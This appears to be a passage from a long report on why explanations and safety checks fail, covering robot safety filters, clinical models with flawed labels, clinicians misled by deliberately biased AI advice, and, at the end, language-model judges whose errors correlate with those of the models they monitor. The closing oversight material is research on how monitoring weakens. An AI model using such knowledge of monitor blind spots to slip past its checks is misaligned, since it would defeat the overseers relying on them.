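where missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it did not. With a target α of 20% and a step size λ of 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. A fixed upper limit keeps the filter from searching latent states that are too far away to be physically meaningful.

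Cao and Bansal tested the method on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs across four filters. The runs replayed successful and failed throws to measure how many failures each filter could prevent. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter prevented many failures. UNISafe did too, because such a throw was unlike the training data. The other two filters mostly failed. When the images arrived ten steps late, the best alternative prevented only half as many failures as the new filter. Cao and Bansal suspect that UNISafe still classed the delayed images as similar to the training data.

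UNISafe had the lowest failure rate in a simulated task with mismatches of this kind, but it often made the robot stall. The new filter is also an incomplete solution, because it reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. Its statistical guarantee limits how often the error exceeds the radius, but does not ensure that the robot stays safe.

The method can also produce a useful explanation. In the simulation, an arm had to carry a globe past a vase, and Cao and Bansal decoded both the predicted latent state and the worst case within the radius. The worst-case picture showed the vase toppling, which explained why the filter had stepped in. This is more informative than the predicted picture alone because it allows for some error in the model. But the search covers only latent states, so the decoded picture cannot show a danger that the latent state cannot represent.

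The error signal depends on the encoder for the same reason. A new image is evidence from outside the world model, but the filter compares it with the prediction only after the encoder has compressed it. In the example with the growing hidden number, the predicted and inferred latent states are always zero, so the error is too. The two runs of the cart with the pole-only encoder likewise had identical error histories. The type of encoder that Cao and Bansal use takes both the image and the prediction as inputs, so the two latent states are not entirely separate estimates.

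For the warehouse robot on a wet floor, the method would probably work if the latent state included the robot's position. The robot would slide further than predicted and the prediction error would rise, but only after the braking had begun to fail. If the latent state left out whatever the water changed, the error would not rise.

### A separate encoder for safety

If the filter and its monitors share an encoder, an obvious remedy is to give the filter its own. In November 2026, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compared this design with two that rely on the world model's encoder. A planner steered a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze, using a camera image and the ball's position and velocity. In each episode, a block at a random place in the maze was visible in the image but did not affect the position and velocity readings.

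The first filter used the planner's latent state unchanged. For the second, the researchers also trained the world model's encoder to predict which actions were safe. The third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Each filter's threshold was calibrated to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

The researchers also created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter distinguished the two scenes if it allowed the action only in the safe one.

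| | Planner's encoder | Planner's encoder, also trained on safety | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder was far better at keeping the block in its latent state. The planner reached as many goals with this filter as with no filter, and collisions with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 1%.

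The planner's encoder produced almost identical latent states for the two scenes in each pair. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 and accepting it in 116. An explanation based on that latent state could hardly have differed between the two scenes either, even though the block was plainly visible in the camera image.

The planner's world model had been trained on the additional task that Toso and colleagues recommend. That task preserves information about what the robot's actions can change. The ball cannot move the block, so the task need not preserve information about the block. The result suggests that this gap matters in practice.

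All three filters met their target of accepting about 2% of hazards overall, but the filter with the planner's encoder accepted more than 15% of the hazards the block caused. Someone who saw only the overall rate would have had no reason to suspect the filter was ignoring the block.

To compare the encoders without depending on a particular classifier, the researchers grouped similar latent states and actions into cells, then measured the share of safe actions whose cell also contained a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these safe actions to avoid accepting any recorded hazard. The share was 96 to 97% for the planner's encoder, 94 to 96% for the one also trained on safety, and 44 to 46% for the separate encoder. Engineers could run this test before deploying a filter, since it needs only recorded actions with labels.

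The comparison covers one maze and one world model. The ball also hit a wall in 6% of episodes with the separate-encoder filter, compared with 1% or less with the other two, perhaps partly because those two filters stopped the ball so often. Without a filter, the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes.

A separate encoder makes the filter less dependent on the planner, but the filter's explanation still depends on the filter. An explanation that starts from the new latent state lacks whatever the new encoder discards. The two encoders in the maze also received the same images. The paper proves that a second encoder can recover information the first one dropped only if the observation contained it. A second encoder for the colour camera would therefore not have revealed the wax's temperature.

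All three filters also learned from the same incomplete labels. When the researchers trained the encoders, they counted an action as hazardous only if the ball hit something while braking afterwards, not during the action itself. They corrected this only for the evaluation.

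## Clinical models that learned the wrong signal

Each training example comes with a label, the answer a model should learn to predict. If developers choose a label that differs from what they care about, a model can learn to predict the wrong thing even with good inputs and an encoder that discards nothing important. A faithful explanation then describes how the model predicts the wrong thing. Several clinical models have gone wrong because of their labels or how their data were collected, and hospital records later helped researchers trace the faults.

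### Health costs as a label for medical need

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use software to choose candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial product, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Patients with a risk score above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the program.

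The algorithm took in a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, as a stand-in for medical need. This choice seemed reasonable because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record costs carefully, and most similar products used the same label.

But a patient's costs also depend on how much care they get. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, less trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

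Suppose one patient needs $10,000 worth of care and gets all of it, while another needs $12,000 worth and gets only $9,600. A perfect predictor of costs ranks the second patient below the first. If a nurse asked for the most important features behind the second patient's score, the answer might be diabetes, two emergency visits and high costs last year, which are all sensible reasons to think someone needs help. The mistake was choosing to predict cost rather than need, and a list of inputs doesn't show that choice. Race would not be on the list either, so someone checking for racial bias would probably have found it reassuring.

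Comparing the predictions with later costs would not have revealed the fault either, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of risk scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The fault showed only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with actual illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings confirmed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score. These measurements are especially useful because diagnosis counts also depend on access to care. People who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses, in which case the true gap was even larger.

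In a simulation that removed the health gap between Black and white patients with equal scores, the share of Black patients among the automatic candidates rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models that differed only in the label they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Both models drew on the same inputs, so lists of their important features could have looked similar.

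Doctors had a chance to correct the algorithm. For each patient above the 55th percentile, the software showed the patient's doctor information from the medical record and asked whether the patient would benefit from the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors' knowledge of their patients therefore corrected at most a small part of the bias, although administrative rules also affected who could enroll.

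The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. Changing only the label reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

### A sepsis alarm and the doctors' own suspicions

Sepsis is organ failure caused by an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In the late 2010s Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. At one hospital described in Aquino (2019), when the score reached a threshold, a pop-up prompted the clinician to open a set of sepsis orders or give a reason not to, for example that the patient was already getting appropriate treatment. The model's inputs included vital signs, other illnesses, blood counts and the presence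 of various drugs.

This model had a questionable label too, because Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis in the training data. Critics quoted by MedCity News (2021) objected that such a model learns to predict who will be billed for sepsis rather than who develops it. The model's inputs caused a further problem because they included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection.

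Epic did offer explanations. According to its *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), clinicians could hover over the score to see what the model took into account, and customers had access to details of its development. But a doctor who suspects an infection might order an antibiotic, which raises the score and triggers an alert that lists the antibiotic among the reasons. That explanation is faithful and medically plausible, but it partly repeats the doctor's own suspicion as if it were a second opinion. If the doctor overlooks the infection and orders nothing, the score doesn't get that increase, so the model is least helpful with the patients for whom the doctor most needs a separate check.

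The first large outside test came from the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays against a definition of sepsis based on clinical criteria. The paper measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model reached 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 183 of the patients whose sepsis it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

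Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. It also cited work from Colorado in which the model was more accurate than the warning score in use there. Neither reply addresses how much the model relied on what doctors already suspected.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this directly with 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020. They took the highest score from each stay, but varied the point after which they ignored further scores. The strictest version stopped at the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, which was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis in 85% of cases. At the hospital's alert threshold, the results were as follows:

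| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the staff suspected anything, the model did no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that she and her colleagues suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

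The model's reliance on doctors' suspicion explains at most part of the drop, because any model has less data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion, and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without data on doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell more, from 0.62 to 0.47. The method may also have put both models at a disadvantage, because it used each patient's highest score. A patient without sepsis could have days of scores, while a patient with sepsis might have only a few hours. The comparison suggests that doctors' orders contributed to the Epic model's apparent accuracy, but it can't establish exactly how much.

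### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each health system trains it on its own patients, and the training labels now come from Sepsis-3, a clinical definition, instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organizations still used the original.

The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for it at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Counting only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis lowered the new version's range slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. In that analysis, its correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first sign, depending on the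 site. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

However, the label still depends on clinicians' judgement. To find cases of Sepsis-3 in medical records, researchers need evidence that someone suspected an infection, so they look for a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated counts as not having sepsis. If the model also gives this patient a low score, the evaluation counts its prediction as correct, even though both the model and the clinicians missed the sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not include untreated cases.

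Alerts can also influence the label, because a clinician who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help qualify the patient as a recorded case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model went live, so this effect was probably small. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this effect by running the new version on 198,494 hospital visits without showing anyone the scores. The new version's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89.

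Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test by Kamran and colleagues, and concluded that the model lost no significant accuracy before clinicians recognized sepsis. This result is not very informative for Sepsis-3, because the study already placed the onset of sepsis at the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotics, so ignoring scores after those orders could hardly make a difference. Lactate tests were not used to set the onset, and when Dutta and colleagues ignored scores after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Another measure, which reflects how many flagged patients really have sepsis, improved, so the restriction may also have changed which patients were in the comparison. The four-site study gives better evidence about accuracy before clinicians recognize sepsis, since it counted lactate orders as a sign of suspicion and still found only a small drop.

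A correct prediction of the label may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports that 153 clinicians, given descriptions of eight real cases, chose to start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. If those cases are typical, a model could warn of Sepsis-3 five hours in advance and still be two hours behind an attentive clinician. An explanation of the warning would not reveal the delay, because it would only give the reasons for expecting Sepsis-3.

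### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks meant to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came largely from different sources. Hospitals differ in how they position patients, process images and mark left and right on the film, so a network could learn to recognize the source instead of the disease, even if the labels were correct.

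Testing on more images from the same sources does not reveal such a shortcut. Suppose 95% of the infected patients' images have a round marker and 95% of the uninfected patients' images have a square one. A network that uses only the marker will be right 95% of the time, both in training and on new images from the same collection. At a hospital that puts a round marker on every image, it will classify every patient as infected.

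The heat maps and the swapped markers showed only that the networks used the markers. The drop in performance at other hospitals showed that no one could rely on the networks to detect the disease. That drop alone would not have revealed the reason, since performance can also fall because the patients are older or less ill.

Heat maps are most useful when they highlight something obviously irrelevant, such as a marker. If the map had highlighted the lungs, a radiologist would probably have found it convincing, even though the network could have been responding to a difference in contrast between two hospitals' machines, which can also be visible in the lungs. A heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the network's output, not which features of those parts mattered. Testing on data from another hospital can expose both kinds of shortcut without anyone having to guess where they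 are.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

In one well-known case, an explanation did expose a dangerous error. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They used a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

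The log-odds express a probability in a form that lets contributions be added, and b is a constant. The full model also had terms for some pairs of features. Doctors could check each term separately to see whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, and the term for asthma lowered it.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain why pneumonia patients with asthma nonetheless died less often than others. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and that 15% of those with asthma would die under ordinary care but only 5% die with intensive care. A model trained on these outcomes would correctly predict that patients with asthma die half as often as the others. If a hospital then sent them home because of that prediction,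 their death rate could rise to 15% or more.

In the 1990s, a program that learned readable rules from the same data had already produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The team also had a more accurate neural network but decided against using it on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind it contained. With the model from 2015, developers could remove or correct the asthma term.

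The error was found because readers could understand the model and knew, independently of it, about the disease and how hospitals treat it. A less detailed explanation might have hidden the error from the same readers. For example, a list of the most important features could have included asthma without stating that it lowered the predicted risk. That list would have looked right to a doctor, who expects asthma to matter.

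Legibility also helps less when the error matches what readers expect. Epic's first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which likewise adds up contributions, and the company said administrators could see the full formula. But if antibiotics raise a patient's sepsis score, that looks sensible, since patients with sepsis do receive antibiotics. To see the problem, a reader would have to ask when the antibiotic order entered the record and who placed it. The formula does not contain that information, but Kamran and colleagues found it in the hospital's timestamps.

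## How clinicians respond to explanations of wrong advice

The doctors who noticed the asthma rule in the pneumonia model were examining the model, but a doctor on a ward receives a prediction, with a heat map or a paragraph of reasons, while examining a patient. Hospitals still rely on that doctor as the last independent check on the software, and explanations are supposed to improve the check. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians advice that the researchers knew was wrong.

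### Heat maps of the wrong body part

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged the first two cases without AI to set a baseline. The next six cases included AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that most influenced each prediction.

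One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the researchers had trained the model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs. As with the warehouse robot on the wet floor, the explanation faithfully showed what a faulty model relied on. But here, anyone who knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs could see the fault in the explanation.

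Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The predictions changed that figure by the following numbers of percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, but the interval for that benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss. Even with the maps, the clinicians did worse than they had without AI.

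Jabbour told The Hospitalist that she and her colleagues had considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice them and stop relying on the model. The lost accuracy came mainly from false positives, in which clinicians diagnosed illnesses the patients didn't have. The experiment was a web survey with participants younger than the average clinician, so the effect could be larger or smaller on a real ward. But the participants had plenty of other evidence, including the X-ray itself.

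Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone could take it for a quirk of the display or a hint about where to look, and never conclude that the model is not detecting pneumonia. In the Bayes example, the value of an explanation depended on how often it looks sound when the safeguard is wrong. For a heat map of the wrong body part, an engineer would probably have estimated that rate as near zero, which would have been too low.

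### Better answers without better checking

A team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in a 2024 experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays and received a diagnosis for each, supposedly from an AI tool. Radiologists had in fact prepared the advice and explanations so that the wrong advice would look realistic too. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. One group saw boxes drawn around the relevant parts of the X-ray, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

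The last three rows of this table follow from the study's published counts:

| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians right when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians right when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Physicians right overall | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| Physician and advice both wrong | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.70 | 0.56 |

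Physicians made more correct diagnoses overall with the boxes, so a hospital that measured only average accuracy would choose them. But the whole gain came from cases in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, physicians did slightly worse with the boxes, although the difference was far from statistically significant and the study had few such cases. Physicians with boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong.

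The error correlation, ρ, shows how little the physicians worked as a separate check. The researchers chose at random which X-rays would come with wrong advice, so case difficulty can't explain the correlation. If the physicians had ignored the advice, ρ would have been close to zero. It was higher with boxes than with the comparison image, mainly because physicians shown boxes made fewer mistakes of their own, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes came from the advice. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't establish whether either kind of explanation was better than a diagnosis alone.

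Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, but still fewer than half (45.5%) when it was wrong.

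### Reasons written by language models

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary medical prose, which should be easier to check than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each wrote free-text diagnoses for 20 real patients, using a short description and at least one scan per patient. A control group worked without a language model. The others received GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in one of three formats: a plain answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning.

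| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first answer) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Wrong diagnosis with wrong reasons: how often they followed it | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Right diagnosis with wrong reasons: how often they followed it | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |

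Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasons help physicians identify and correct the model's errors. That holds in comparison with the list of five, where radiologists followed wrong advice far more often, but not in comparison with the plain answer, where they followed it equally often. Yet every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step format came with a faulty explanation, so there was always a mistake to find. The radiologists also readily accepted a right diagnosis with faulty reasons. They may have recognized the diagnosis from the scan and not cared about the reasons, or not read them closely.

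Part of the gain probably came from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it had to write out its steps. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found that the step-by-step format had an advantage over the plain answer. The advantage was not significant when they kept only the cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong, though this also removed many cases where the advice could have made a difference. The figures for wrong diagnoses rest on four patients in the step-by-step format and five with the plain answer. Current models would make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but that alone doesn't make readers better at spotting the remaining ones.

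The poor result for the list of five is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes people less likely to think of anything missing from it, as in the experiments with pruned fault trees.

Training doctors to be critical of AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to critically evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

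NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which about 70% of participants consulted the AI recommendations. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The flawed set still contained sound advice for three patients. If both groups did equally well on those patients, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy on the other three by about 29 percentage points. The trial measures the harm from wrong advice, but it did not vary the explanations, so it can't separate their effect from the effect of the wrong diagnoses.

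The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people diagnose skin conditions with an AI model and different explanations. Explanations written by a language model made lay people less accurate when the AI was wrong, but the physicians were harder to mislead. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but beginners may know too little to do this.

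### When explanations help

Other experiments have had mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected the performance of clinicians working with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In two studies of clinicians' attitudes, explanations of incorrect advice had the desired effect of lowering trust in the AI.

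Sometimes most of the benefit comes from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The second increase was not statistically significant.

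An explanation is more useful when it points readers to something they can inspect. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about AI that determines the stage of a cancer from scans. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and find the AI's mistakes there, but it did not help them check how the AI had got from the lesions to a stage. Radiologists can look at a lesion on the scan without trusting the AI, but they cannot inspect its rule for combining lesions in the same way.

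Doctors who resist all advice would also be a problem. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. After answering each of four questions, the physicians could consult GPT-4 and change their answer. The right answer to the first question was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, and only 12% initially gave it. With GPT-4's help, average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

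This study did not use deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have rejected bad advice. It does show what a hospital would lose by making doctors ignore AI altogether. The difficulty is getting doctors to follow good advice more readily than bad advice.

### Flags instead of recommendations

To keep clinicians from following wrong advice, changing the form of the advice may work better than adding reasons. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts for *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied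 whether the summary described him as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group had no AI. The other four received output from a language model, GPT-2, which was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest the police for Black or Muslim men. Fine-tuning on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create the bias. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw the same output as a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model suggested medical help.

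Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for Black or Muslim men. With recommendations from the biased model, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men. For example, if they called the police for 30% of white men, they would call for about 40% of Black men. The clinicians' odds ratio for Muslim men was 1.49. The non-experts' odds ratios were 1.55 for Black men and 1.72 for Muslim men. With flags from the same biased model, none of these differences was significant.

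Adam and colleagues also calculated how much a suggestion of police raised the odds that participants called them. A ratio of 1 means no influence:

| | Biased model, recommendation | Biased model, flag | Unbiased model, recommendation | Unbiased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.82 | 0.87 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Non-experts | 3.82 | 0.99 | 2.87 | 1.18 |

There is strong evidence that the biased model's flags had less influence than its recommendations, because the confidence intervals are far apart. The evidence that flags removed the racial disparity is weaker, because the intervals overlap considerably. For clinicians, the interval for Black men is 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags. The baseline is also uncertain, since a summary that explicitly states a man's race may not trigger the prejudices that a name or a voice would.

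Flags reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. Non-experts largely ignored the flags. Clinicians still followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but not the biased model's, which is what one would want. Adam and colleagues aren't certain why, but they suggest that the biased model called for police involvement so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

A flag depends on the model as much as a recommendation does, but it leaves part of the decision to the reader. A participant who sees a flag for violence still has to decide whether the caller needs the police, which is hard to do without rereading the summary. A recommendation with reasons already includes that decision, so the reader can simply check whether the reasons sound plausible. This may be why the form of the advice matters more than added reasons, although the evidence for that comparison comes from separate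 experiments. Adam and colleagues did not test recommendations with reasons.

Whether clinicians see the case or the AI's answer first may matter for the same reason. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that in the dermatology experiments, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more. But looking at the case first is not a complete remedy. The physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment studied each X-ray before the advice appeared, though they did not have to write down their own diagnosis.

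### What the law means by independent review

US law also relies on the clinician as a check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but it can't abolish the requirement for independent review, only interpret it, because the requirement is part of the statute.

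Jabbour's results test the idea behind the exemption but not the exemption directly, because software that reads chest X-rays does not qualify for it. The University of Michigan notes that the FDA has asked developers more generally to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

In the statute, "independently" describes the professional's review, not where the basis comes from. Software could therefore arguably meet the criterion even if the model that made the recommendation also produced every reason for it. Suppose a program recommends a drug dose and displays the patient's weight, the kidney test result and the relevant page of a published guideline. A doctor can confirm all three and redo the arithmetic, which would reveal whether the program used the wrong row of the table. If a language model instead recommends the dose and writes a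 paragraph to justify it, and it has the guideline's limit wrong, the dose and the paragraph can share the error. The paragraph would then be consistent with the dose, so reviewing it may not reveal the mistake.

She would discover the error by opening the guideline, so whether her review is independent depends on what she consults besides the model's text. Physicians in the study by Goh and colleagues asked for AI chatbots to support their recommendations with evidence-based citations. Citations would make an independent review easier, provided the doctor opens the cited source rather than taking the citation as proof.

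The criterion also concerns only whether a clinician is able to review the recommendation independently. Jabbour's participants were able to, since they had the symptoms, the laboratory results and the X-ray, none of which came from the model, and half of them had a heat map that revealed the fault, but their accuracy still fell. To find out whether independent review works in practice, a regulator would have to ask developers how often clinicians reject the software's wrong recommendations, and whether they do so more often when they can see the basis for a recommendation.

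## Language models that check other language models

Language models write far more than people can review, so developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to check the first. The judge decides whether the first model's answer or work on a task is acceptable, and often gives its reasons in a few sentences. Judges grade benchmark answers, filter training data, supply the reward signal in training and monitor models in use.

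If a judge model and the model it checks learned the same misconception from similar training data, the judge will approve the mistake and may give a convincing reason for doing so. People tend to be reassured when the judge raises no objection.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Raw agreement makes models look more alike than they are, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If the real figure is 91%, their similarity is

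(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5,

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The paper's own measure, CAPA, has the same form, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

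*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

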